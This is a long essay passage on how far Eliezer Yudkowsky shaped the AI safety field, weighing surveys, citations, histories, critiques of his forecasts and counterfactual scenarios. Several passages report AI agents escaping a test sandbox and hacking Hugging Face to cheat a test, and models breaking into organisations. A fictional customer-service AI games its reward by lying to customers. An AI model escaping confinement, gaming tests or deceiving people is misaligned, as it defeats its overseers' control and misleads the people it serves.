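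These figures are about effective altruism, which people can join without caring about AI, but they still suggest that LessWrong mattered most to the earlier recruits. LessWrong's surveys of its own users can't settle the matter, because everyone who answers has already found LessWrong. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, a questionnaire whose organisers asked people where they first met the subject, had a similar problem because it went out through the Effective Altruism Forum and a Facebook group for discussing AI safety, among other places. The organisers expected about 100 replies.

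Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, looked beyond these groups and interviewed close to 100 AI researchers. Only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*. The subject was not yet familiar to the profession as a whole, so whatever Yudkowsky had created was still a fairly small community by comparison.

### What citations leave out

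In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) analysed the literature and found that research activity increased significantly from 2015. They identified value alignment as the most important long-term topic. Yudkowsky had been working on it since 2001, but Wiener had raised it in 1960, so the topic's importance doesn't show whether later researchers learned of it from Yudkowsky or Wiener.

Reference lists can't easily show this either. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how LessWrong users discuss AI, credits the theory of alignment in its background section to researchers "such as" Yudkowsky (2001), Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012). A citation count would weight the three equally, but Yudkowsky regards his 2001 work as obsolete, and Bostrom's 2012 paper built on Omohundro's. The citations are a fair guide to who published early but a poor one to whose work researchers use.

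Citations of papers with several authors can also omit Yudkowsky's name. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* credits the analysis in *Corrigibility* to "Soares et al." in a section on Bostrom, so readers have to check the notes to learn that Yudkowsky was a co-author.

Researchers also tend to stop citing an idea's source once everyone in their field knows the idea, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". A researcher who writes that an AI might resist being switched off may cite Omohundro, Bostrom, a recent textbook or nobody. This affects all early authors, but Yudkowsky more than Bostrom, because academics are more comfortable citing a book from a university press than a blog post or an e-mail.

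Much of the argument also took place outside the venues that bibliographic databases cover. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer, describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. One of those strengths is a record of who drew on whose work. Wei Dai's debt to Yudkowsky's hints about decision theory is known mainly because Dai chose to describe it.

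*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship among 4,564 researchers who had published at least two papers on AI safety or ethics. It uses co-authorship rather than citations, which it treats as a noisy sign of whether one researcher has taken up another's ideas. These researchers made up 22 per cent of the authors in its data, and the rest had contributed to only one paper.

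Co-authorship is a worse measure of Yudkowsky's influence than citation, though. It would link him to Christiano through their 2013 paper on logic, although Christiano later rejected his agenda, and would miss a student who read the Sequences and changed careers but never wrote a paper with him.

### How historians divide the credit

In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone tell the history through individual thinkers, with Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the main figures of the 2000s. They credit Yudkowsky with moving the subject towards decision theory and mathematics. But they note that AI research in general was turning towards models of rational agents at the time, so part of the change might have happened without him.

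Burden and colleagues date the next era from shortly after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In their account, Yudkowsky was prominent when the subject was small and theoretical, and the later influx of researchers and money was due to Bostrom's book and to deep learning, the use of large neural networks, which had advanced rapidly since 2012.

They write that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute but don't mention his co-founders, the Atkinses. The chapter is also an insider's view. It appeared in a book edited by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded after Yudkowsky won him over.

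In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues argue that effective altruism, longtermism (the view that improving the far future should be a priority) and the study of existential risk drew several overlapping communities into one. They examine four activities that sustain this community: career advice and online forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

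The paper by Ahmed and colleagues opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. Yudkowsky is relevant to that path mainly because he founded one of the forums and influenced the book. The other steps depend on student groups, career advisers and employers. The paper also stresses the money that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022, which paid for many organisations and projects before his company went bankrupt later that year.

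These accounts differ partly because their authors were looking for different things. Someone writing a history of ideas has to attribute the ideas to people, and will usually settle on a few leading thinkers. Someone studying how a community recruits and pays its members will find institutions, and could easily overlook a person who wrote the texts that the first members read. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter with a similar emphasis, describes the field's donors as unusually focused on technical questions, such as how to align AI systems with human values, rather than social ones. That focus fits the way Yudkowsky framed the danger, but donors who had made their money in technology might have preferred technical work anyway.

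Chronologies credit the widest range of people and organizations. Timelines Wiki's summary of 2016 lists the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, OpenAI's growing safety work, the new Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the Obama administration's efforts to understand the subject. It calls the paper, which Christiano co-wrote, a landmark. Its summary of 2017 mentions Yudkowsky's institute as a recipient of donations from people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency. Such a list can't show whether an essay from 2008 inspired any of these events.

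Some writers start the history much earlier. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of machines dominating people to Wiener's 1960 essay, then draws on Ahmed and her colleagues to describe the culture behind much of today's research and policy.

### Where the evidence agrees

Yudkowsky appears in the surveys, the literature and the histories as one of a few important early figures, always alongside Bostrom. Open Philanthropy's respondents named both men's works, the study of LessWrong's discussions cites both, and Burden and his co-authors build their account of the 2000s around them. These sources are not independent, because many of the respondents and authors had read the same books and forums and had probably absorbed the same idea of who mattered.

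The bibliometric study and the academic history also roughly agree that rapid growth began just after *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy's survey can't confirm that timing, although its median respondent first met these ideas in 2015. Rose and Zabel deliberately chose people who became known to their advisers after mid-2017, which typically happened two to four years after respondents first met the ideas. The survey would therefore have produced a date near 2015 even if the field had been growing steadily since 2005.

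The sources disagree most about how large a part Yudkowsky played. He looks more important in surveys of what people read than in paper counts or funding records. We should expect this, because he did much of his recruiting through essays and a fan novel, which readers remember but rarely cite.

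## The prophet story and the cult story

Yudkowsky's warmest admirers and harshest critics often agree that AI safety began with him. His admirers say he saw the danger decades early and events have proved him right. Critics describe a self-taught writer who gathered followers around a prediction of doom that nothing could disprove. Both sides then use his reliability to decide whether anyone should listen to the field, which would be a mistake even if he had founded it alone.

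### The admirers' account

When Yudkowsky took up Friendly AI, very few professional researchers worked on the danger from AI. He argued that a capable machine would pursue its goal in ways its makers hadn't wanted, and that they would struggle to confine it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did something similar on a small scale. DT Next's *Loss of control* describes how they found flaws in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, got out, and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. The journalist had met Soares in May and thought it premature to write about extinction, but reconsidered after the attack.

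The danger became front-page news in September. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Few people had noticed when Hubinger gave a similar warning in a 2022 talk, while working for a little-known nonprofit.

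That detail comes from a Washington Post report on the movement's growing influence, which appeared in Spanish as La Nación's *Durante años advirtieron que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (2026). The report also quotes Nathan Lambert, formerly a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert had not taken seriously Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would take over software engineering, but he now leaves his own coding to AI. He credits AI safety advocates with remarkable foresight about the technology, but warns that being right about recent trends doesn't make their more speculative predictions true, and that a decade of success can give people a god complex.

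Lambert's praise is weak evidence for the prophet story, because his example is Amodei's forecast about programming. The example supports the view that a community of people who took AI seriously early on anticipated its progress better than their critics did. Yudkowsky helped gather that community, but he can't take credit for every correct forecast its members made.

### A leader or a lineage?

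Barnett and colleagues rely most openly on a single figure, Yudkowsky. Answering the community's "central figure" was reasonable, but it limits what they can prove. If the community has no unifying argument, as they say, then refuting Yudkowsky's argument does not refute the others. Watkins's profile depends on Yudkowsky in the same way.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, describe a much older lineage. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) they group seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle back to the early 20th-century eugenics movement and argue that it motivates both the companies racing to build AGI and the people who warn about it. Yudkowsky is an important member of this lineage, but if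 Gebru and Torres are right, he can't have created the field alone, because he inherited much of its outlook.

The science journalist Adam Becker also takes a wide view in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He criticises Yudkowsky at length, along with Kurzweil, the longtermist philosophers and the billionaires who want to settle space. He argues that they share a faith that technology will save humanity from its problems, even from death, so his criticism would still have targets without Yudkowsky.

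Other critics leave out the movement's thinkers and blame AI companies. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. Companies may well spread the story because it makes their products sound powerful, but they didn't invent it. Wiener and Good published their warnings around 1960, when there was no AI industry to benefit.

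Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at thezvi that by October 2026 personal attacks on anyone associated with AI safety had become the main way of resisting the new alarm, with effective altruism as the chief target. He opposes the people he is describing, so he may exaggerate how little they argue about AI itself. But if he is right about the target, people can now tell the cult story without making Yudkowsky the villain.

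### From the founder to the field

The inference that the prophet and cult stories share has three steps:

1. Yudkowsky created the field.
2. The people in it believe that AI is dangerous because he told them so.
3. Their warnings are therefore only as reliable as he is.

The evidence on publications, money and recruitment already shows that Yudkowsky did not create the field alone. The claim that people believe in AI risk because of him is partly true. Tallinn credits Yudkowsky with persuading him, and many early recruits read the Sequences. But Christiano learned Yudkowsky's arguments thoroughly and then rejected his picture of how AI would develop. Hinton and Bengio say recent language models changed their minds.

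The last step fails even for people whom Yudkowsky did persuade. It judges a claim by its origin when the reasons for it can be examined, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026) makes a case for concern from three premises: AI already surpasses people in some important areas, companies are improving it quickly, and nobody knows how to keep it reliably in line with human goals. A critic can dispute any of these premises or argue that they don't add up to extinction, but Yudkowsky's character has no bearing on either question.

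Gebru and Torres's history has the same limitation. An idea with roots in eugenics may carry some of its assumptions, such as the belief that intelligence is a single quantity by which minds can be ranked. That gives readers a reason to check for them, but it doesn't make the idea false. Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on this history, that engineers can test a system only against a definition of what it should do, and that nobody can write such a definition for a machine meant to do everything.

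Origins do matter when people rely on testimony. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a grave danger, and each expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real. If $n$ experts reach their views independently, the odds become

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 2^{n}$$

With five independent experts, the probability rises to 78 per cent. If four of them are repeating the fifth, they provide only one piece of evidence, and the probability is 18 per cent. Yudkowsky's influence on a researcher is therefore a good reason not to count that researcher as a separate witness, but not a reason to ignore their arguments.

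### Garfinkel's review of the forecasts

In June 2022, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel challenged Yudkowsky's reputation as a forecaster in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, most of which he wrote after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post. He argued that readers shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's risk estimates more than those of other intelligent people who had studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel took the risk seriously himself, giving misaligned AI a low-to-middle single-digit percentage chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. He named Yudkowsky and Bostrom together as the people most responsible for developing and popularising the concern.

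The first of Garfinkel's six cases was about nanotechnology. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive no later than 2010, and he was virtually certain that somebody would deliberately misuse it. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky was only about 20, but he found the case relevant because Yudkowsky was once again predicting near-certain death from an emerging technology. One defender compared bringing up the case to digging up a school essay. Garfinkel replied that people don't usually found an organisation based on the conclusions of their school essays and devote years of work to them.

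The next case was Yudkowsky's belief that his own team might build AGI. In 2001 the institute expected its AI to "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the same passage, it called this only a guess that depended on funding, so the prediction was less confident than Garfinkel implied. In 2005, though, Yudkowsky was still describing a theory that he thought would let a few brilliant programmers build AGI. On his homepage he disowns what he wrote in 2001 or earlier, but that doesn't cover the 2005 claim.

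Garfinkel considered those two cases fairly clear failures and the next three more disputable. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would have a few deep insights, write an AI that could reprogram itself, and set off an intelligence explosion without needing much computing power. When Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky thought that plausible only at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Twenty orders of magnitude is a factor of

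$$10^{20} = 100{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

Garfinkel thought a claim of even half as many orders of magnitude would need far better support than Yudkowsky gave. One of Yudkowsky's arguments was that the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte. That suggests the program for a mind could be short, but not that finding it or training the resulting system would take little computing power. The AI systems of the following decade needed enormous computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. Garfinkel conceded that Hanson had also been wrong when he praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

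Garfinkel's fourth case was that Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thought the arguments of the time depended too heavily on a sudden takeoff to justify that confidence. A defender answered that it makes little difference whether an AI takes a week or a year to surpass people, since they would have little time to react either way. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a takeoff to last a year or so, but it doesn't answer someone who expects a decade of gradual progress.

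The fifth case was about "coherence arguments", which start from Omohundro's point that an agent nobody can exploit behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a machine that does nothing maximises a function that assigns the highest value to doing nothing. The mathematics alone therefore can't show that a machine will seek power. After the discussion, Garfinkel said he might drop this case, because Yudkowsky may have meant something more defensible.

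Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of this mixed record. A defender reasonably replied that Yudkowsky had disowned the early forecasts and still believed the later arguments, so critics could say he was wrong about the later ones but not that he was hiding a change of mind. Yudkowsky had also mocked his own 1999 forecasts in a later dialogue. A narrower version of Garfinkel's complaint still has some force, since Yudkowsky had written much less about how those failures should affect his present confidence.

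### How much do six cases show?

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked". He explained afterwards that he had read old papers and mailing lists some years earlier to learn the movement's history, and had come away thinking that a dramatic and overconfident belief guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He then used the examples that came to mind. He hadn't fully read some of the texts, and thought there was about a 50 per cent chance he would want to correct something.

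Examples chosen this way can refute the claim Garfinkel kept hearing, that Yudkowsky's judgement is exceptionally reliable, but they can't measure how often he is right.

The most substantial reply, apparently by the researcher Richard Ngo, was that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He argued that cautious people have cleaner records because they make fewer big claims, and that hindsight makes it easy to underestimate how badly most of us would have done at inventing the arguments for AI risk. He accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident and recommended discounting his figures while still taking his general outlook seriously.

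He gave a rough calculation. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the claims behind his research, and everyone else gives them 10 per cent. Halve Yudkowsky's figure and give him 30 per cent of the weight, and the result is

$$0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.205$$

This is about twice the figure you would get by ignoring him, a difference that rarely changes a decision about funding his kind of research. Another commenter replied that the exact figure matters enormously for other decisions. Work to stop an engineered plague from ending humanity is worthwhile only if AI doesn't end humanity anyway. That work loses half its value if doom from AI is 50 per cent likely, and all but a ten-thousandth of it if doom is 99.99 per cent likely.

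Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said this was a separate question from whether his probabilities deserved unusual weight. He also imagined that Yudkowsky had written everything and published nothing, and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his forecasts would be just as reliable as they are now. The example separates two questions that the prophet and cult stories combine: how much of the field Yudkowsky caused, which is a matter of history, and how far to trust him, which depends on his record and his reasons.

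### The reception of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, placed the book in a line with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable*. He thought its remedy, a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, set it apart. He found the argument vivid but incomplete, because it didn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a hostile AI would win, or what would happen in the years before such an AI existed.

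Kraus's last question concerned a weakness in the book's central story. Its AI, Sable, is clever enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do almost no safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague that Sable starts. Kraus thought society would be more alert by the time an AI was that capable. Yudkowsky had told Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus called this premature, but he also thought it far too early for sceptics to celebrate.

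Barnett and colleagues were much harsher. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced a species that craves ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

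They also object that no observation seems to count against the theory. If a chatbot behaves badly, it has revealed its alien drives, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. By that reasoning, they write, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone. They conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science, because it consists of long chains of reasoning about an all-powerful being that nobody has met.

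This is the cult story's best argument, because it is about method and doesn't depend on claims about Yudkowsky's personality. But it proves less than Barnett and colleagues suggest. As one reader of their essay replied, some dangers may appear only in systems more capable than today's. If so, both sides should expect today's systems to behave well, and that good behaviour isn't evidence for either side. Another reader pointed out that a superintelligence needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish human with the same power would be dangerous too. Barnett and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, because they run an AI company that critics say will help to destroy the world.

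The book didn't hold the public's attention by itself. In March 2026, six months after publication, Soares was a guest on a Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy podcast episode called *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* A month later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that most experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

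### What the events of 2025 and 2026 tested

The table compares Yudkowsky's main predictions with what had happened by early October 2026.

| Prediction | Outcome so far | Others who said something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010, with catastrophic misuse | Wrong | Drexler guessed about 2013 for the technology |
| His institute's AI surpasses people by 2020 | Wrong | None outside the institute |
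| A small team with little computing power gets there first | Looks wrong | Hanson argued the opposite |
| AIs pursue useful means that nobody asked for | Supported | Omohundro and Bostrom |
| AIs escape confinement | Supported on a small scale | Good and Vinge |
| People get only one chance to align a superintelligence | Untested | Disputed by Barnett and colleagues |
| A superintelligence built with present methods kills everyone | Untested | Several authors think it possible |

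Yudkowsky did best on predictions that he shared with other people. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, emphasises that OpenAI's agents were evidently doing things that would make their goals easier to achieve. Omohundro described this tendency in 2008. Mother Jones adds that some of the agents were "sacrificing" themselves for the group's goals. This also fits Omohundro's reasoning, because he expected a machine to protect itself only as a means to its goal.

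The escape resembled Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment less closely, because OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in the software and didn't have to persuade anyone.

The attack also partly supports Barnett and colleagues' view. Eight months earlier, they had named reward hacking, in which a system games its own test, among the most plausible risks. They had also predicted a period when AIs would be strong enough to cause trouble but not to take over, so people could notice problems and fix them. After the attack, Anthropic reviewed its systems and found that its models had broken into three organisations. But the attack counts against Barnett and colleagues' confidence that successive versions become steadily easier to control.

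Several researchers have become more worried without adopting Yudkowsky's forecast. Christiano, who had long expected a gradual takeoff, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He thinks most people could die. The philosopher Seth Lazar used to argue for focusing on AI's more immediate harms. He told the Washington Post that rogue agents could cause havoc within a year or two, but he still thought that predicting extinction went too far.

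Sara Hooker, who runs an AI start-up and used to work at Google DeepMind, asked in the same report where Hubinger's 10 per cent came from. Nobody can calculate that figure from past cases, because there aren't any. The break-ins show that current systems can pursue a goal past the limits their makers set, but not how much harder a superintelligence would be to stop, which Yudkowsky's near-certainty depends on.

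### An ally's complaint

The October 2026 debate between Holly Elmore and Liron Shapira doesn't fit either story. Both want AI development paused. Shapira calls Yudkowsky the man who "laid the foundation" for the movement, while Elmore has blocked Yudkowsky on social media and says he damages the cause's reputation on purpose. She also says she felt betrayed by a photograph he took as an homage to one with the blogger Aella.

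Elmore's more serious objection is to Yudkowsky's old plan, in which his institute would build a powerful AI and use it for a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. She calls this a coup, since nobody had asked the rest of humanity, and says Yudkowsky has never reflected on whether it was acceptable. Shapira replies that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the work advanced, and that his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, already took account of people's consent. But under that proposal the AI would act on what people would want if they were wiser, which is different from asking them.

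Elmore also described how quickly people simplify a movement's history. Her volunteers met congressional staff about four days after Coxon's posts and found them far more receptive than before. She said people now remember those posts as the moment they learned of the danger, although she had watched campaigners lay the groundwork for years.

She shares Yudkowsky's fear of superintelligence but rejects his conduct and his plan for preventing disaster, so her view of the danger evidently doesn't depend on her opinion of him.

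## What might have happened without him

Without Yudkowsky, somebody else would almost certainly be working on the dangers of AI by now, if only because language models alarmed researchers such as Hinton and Bengio. Yudkowsky's counterfactual impact therefore depends on how much later the field would have started and how different it would look. The historical record can narrow the estimate of the delay a little, but most claims about how the field would differ are conjecture.

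### How long would a replacement have taken?

Assume that every year there is the same chance of somebody else founding a lasting organisation devoted to AI risk, and call the yearly rate $r$. The expected wait is then $1/r$ years, and the chance that nobody has done it after $t$ years is

$$P(\text{nobody after } t \text{ years}) = e^{-rt}$$

The rates in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured $r$.

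| Yearly rate | Expected wait | Chance of nobody in 10 years | Chance of nobody in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 14% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 37% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 61% | 22% |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 82% | 55% |

Good proposed his association in 1970, thirty years before the Singularity Institute opened. A wait that long would be very surprising at a rate of 0.2 per year. Someone who first thought rates of 0.2 and 0.05 equally likely should, after that wait, favour 0.05 by about 90 to 1.

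But the rate in 1970 may be a poor guide to the rate in 2000. Computers were weak and expensive when Good wrote, and there were no internet millionaires to fund an association. People who shared the worry also had no easy way to find each other before e-mail lists existed.

The contemporaries' papers suggest a higher rate. Over about eleven years, De Garis, Hanson, Joy and Hibbard apparently each reached the subject without Yudkowsky, a rate of 0.36 people a year, but none of them built an organisation around it. If one such person in four eventually would, $r$ is 0.09 and the expected wait is 11 years. If one in ten would, the wait is more than 27 years. Bostrom, Goertzel, Omohundro and Legg raise the estimate only if they would have done the same work without knowing Yudkowsky, which nobody can now establish.

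A rate that rises over time is more realistic. Suppose it was 0.05 from 2000 until 2012, when deep learning began to advance rapidly, and 0.3 after that. The chance that nobody has started by 2012 is 55 per cent, but by 2020 it has fallen to 5 per cent. The expected wait from 2000 is

$$\frac{1-e^{-0.6}}{0.05} + \frac{e^{-0.6}}{0.3} \approx 9.0 + 1.8 = 10.8 \text{ years}$$

where the first term is the average time spent waiting before 2012 and the second is the time after it. The answer isn't very sensitive to the early rate. With 0.1 before 2012 the wait is about 8 years, and with 0.02 it is about 13, because in both cases progress in AI soon brings somebody in. So a delay of roughly a decade is a reasonable guess, provided that deep learning would have had the effect assumed here.

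### A field led from Oxford

Bostrom is the likeliest replacement. FHI's money had nothing to do with Yudkowsky, and by 1998 Bostrom had already separated intelligence from good motives.

Any account of what would have happened without Yudkowsky is guesswork. FHI made AI a core part of its research only around 2010, after several years of contact with him, so without him it would probably have done so later. The chapter that grew into *Superintelligence* might never have become a book. The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses would probably exist anyway, because Bostrom and Omohundro did not need Yudkowsky's theory to reach them.

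The field would have much less decision theory. Wei Dai connected it with AI only because of Yudkowsky's hints, and Oxford's philosophers would have had little reason to invent an updateless theory for machines that rewrite themselves. People disagree about how much this would matter. One early contributor to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, called it an extremely fun field without much connection to aligning the AIs that companies are developing now. He was commenting on *What just happened?*, a 2026 LessWrong retrospective that treats agent foundations as the kind of science that alignment needs.

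There would also be no rationalist community, or at least not one attached to AI safety. A LessWrong user, evalu, in *evalu's shortform*, considers that connection a huge part of what Yudkowsky and his early colleagues achieved. Without it, evalu imagines, people would still take up AI safety, but they would repeat whatever spreads easily, avoid conflict with their allies and be too panicked to think carefully. Someone replied that effective altruists and GiveWell's staff brought careful habits of their own, so the field might have acquired similar standards anyway. Members of a community also naturally tend to credit its virtues for good outcomes.

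An Oxford-led field would have had closer ties to universities. Researchers would have written more for journals and less for forums, and historians could much more easily trace who took ideas from whom. But the field would have attracted fewer people without degrees, and it would have depended on the goodwill of one faculty. By the time Oxford stopped FHI from hiring in 2020, other organizations were also working on AI risk, including some that Tallinn had helped to found after Yudkowsky persuaded him of the danger. Without them, a dispute over university administration might have set the field back for years.

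### A field begun by machine-learning researchers

Without Yudkowsky, the field might have started inside computer science after 2012, when deep learning gave computer scientists a reason to take the danger of AI seriously. Stuart Russell, whose textbook had touched on that danger in 1995, would have been a natural leader.

Computer scientists seem unlikely to have started work on AI risk much earlier. One LessWrong contributor recalls interviews from around 2011 in which about a dozen AI experts rejected Yudkowsky's view that human-level AI could arrive within their lifetimes, and only Jürgen Schmidhuber agreed with it. This slightly oversimplifies, since Legg, who took the prospect very seriously, also gave LessWrong an interview that year. Still, it fits the view that few others would have done Yudkowsky's work in his place before deep learning.

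The field's rapid growth in 2015 and 2016 appears to show that it would soon have started without Yudkowsky. Timelines Wiki lists an open letter on AI, a conference in Puerto Rico and the founding of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2015. In 2016, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Russell, opened at Berkeley.

Several of these events had some connection to Yudkowsky, though. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference and the letter. Karnofsky had argued with the Singularity Institute for years before Open Philanthropy gave large sums to work on AI risk. Russell's centre is the best candidate for an independent beginning, but Russell had already cited Yudkowsky by then.

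Researchers who came to AI risk from engineering would probably have treated it as a list of faults to fix. An alternative history posted on LessWrong in 2025 describes where that could lead. Without Yudkowsky's warnings, language models spread quietly through offices. One telephone company rewards its customer-service AI for closing complaints quickly, and the AI learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologises, the industry adds more monitoring, and suppliers begin to sell "variance control". Hardly anyone asks what a far more capable system would do with a badly chosen target.

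The story's author warns readers that it isn't evidence. It also rules out the people most likely to have replaced Yudkowsky, since Hinton and Russell never become worried in it and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. The story is useful mainly because it describes a way of thinking that engineers could easily have fallen into, in which every fault has a local fix and so nobody has to ask whether the faults have a common cause.

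A later start might not have lost much research if, as one reader of *What just happened?* argued, some sciences can't begin until engineers have built something to study. The reader pointed out that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics. Another replied that James Watt's separate condenser depended on Joseph Black's research on heat. If AI is like steam, engineers and theorists would have needed each other, and a field without fifteen years of early theory would have had to develop some of it in a hurry. Another commenter traced ideas such as deception and inner misalignment more to theorists than to people who worked on machine learning.

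Extinction might also have been a smaller part of the subject. According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, the people most worried about extinction gave up the name "AI safety", and later "AI alignment", as others with lesser concerns adopted them. Yudkowsky eventually coined "AI Notkilleveryoneism". If engineers had started the field, its name would probably have referred to the lesser concerns from the beginning.

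### DeepMind without the introduction to Thiel

The answer depends on how much of Yudkowsky's involvement we remove. If he had merely not introduced Hassabis to Thiel, the two might well have met at the Summit anyway. Tallinn, who later invested in the company, was another possible backer. Funding would probably have come a few months later, or perhaps with no delay at all.

If Yudkowsky had never worked on AI, there would have been no Singularity Institute and no Summit in that form. Thiel might not have been interested in the subject, and Tallinn would have had less reason to be. Few investors in 2010 wanted to pay for AGI research without a product, so losing Thiel's money would have been a serious problem for DeepMind. It might have started a year or two later or on a smaller scale, or its founders might have taken jobs elsewhere.

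The idea for DeepMind would probably have survived without Yudkowsky. Some people say Legg first heard about AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, but Legg credits his forecasts to Kurzweil. If the talk did influence Legg, that can hardly count as an effect of Yudkowsky's later warnings, because at the time Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Legg also met Hassabis without the help of Yudkowsky's institute.

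Deep learning didn't depend on DeepMind. Hinton's group in Toronto made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and a Google team separate from DeepMind published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Without DeepMind, the field would most likely have had less research on game-playing programs and no televised Go matches showing that machines were catching up. Altman and Musk would also have been less afraid of Google, which would have changed how OpenAI began.

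### OpenAI without his influence

OpenAI began partly as a rival to Google, and the rivalry continued after the launch. A commenter on *What just happened?* quotes a 2017 journal entry by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman that came out in Musk's lawsuit. In it, Brockman writes that they would soon remember "the days when enemy was just DM", meaning DeepMind. If Yudkowsky's absence had delayed DeepMind, it would probably have delayed OpenAI too.

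He also more directly reached some of the people involved. Transformer's *Book Review*, an article about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the young Brockman as an avid reader of Yudkowsky's work. It calls Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, an early follower of the movement Yudkowsky helped to start. Neither fact shows that the two men would have chosen other careers without him, since ambitious programmers had plenty of other reasons to go into AI by 2015.

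Altman, Musk or somebody like them would probably still have started an AI company, but in another form. Founding a nonprofit to protect humanity from a rival's superintelligence makes sense only to people who already think superintelligence is possible and dangerous. Without that belief, OpenAI might have been an ordinary start-up. Anthropic seems less likely to have existed, because its founders left OpenAI to start a company that would put more weight on safety, and they would have had less reason to disagree about safety in the first place.

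People around LessWrong also influenced OpenAI by criticising it. Soon after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who became known for writing on LessWrong, objected to the plan to make advanced AI open to everyone. Hassabis then confronted Musk with Alexander's article, according to the same commenter's reading of the court documents. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI it would "make sense to start being less open". OpenAI might have published its most capable systems for longer if nobody had objected, though it later had commercial reasons to keep them private.

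### Did he mostly speed up AI?

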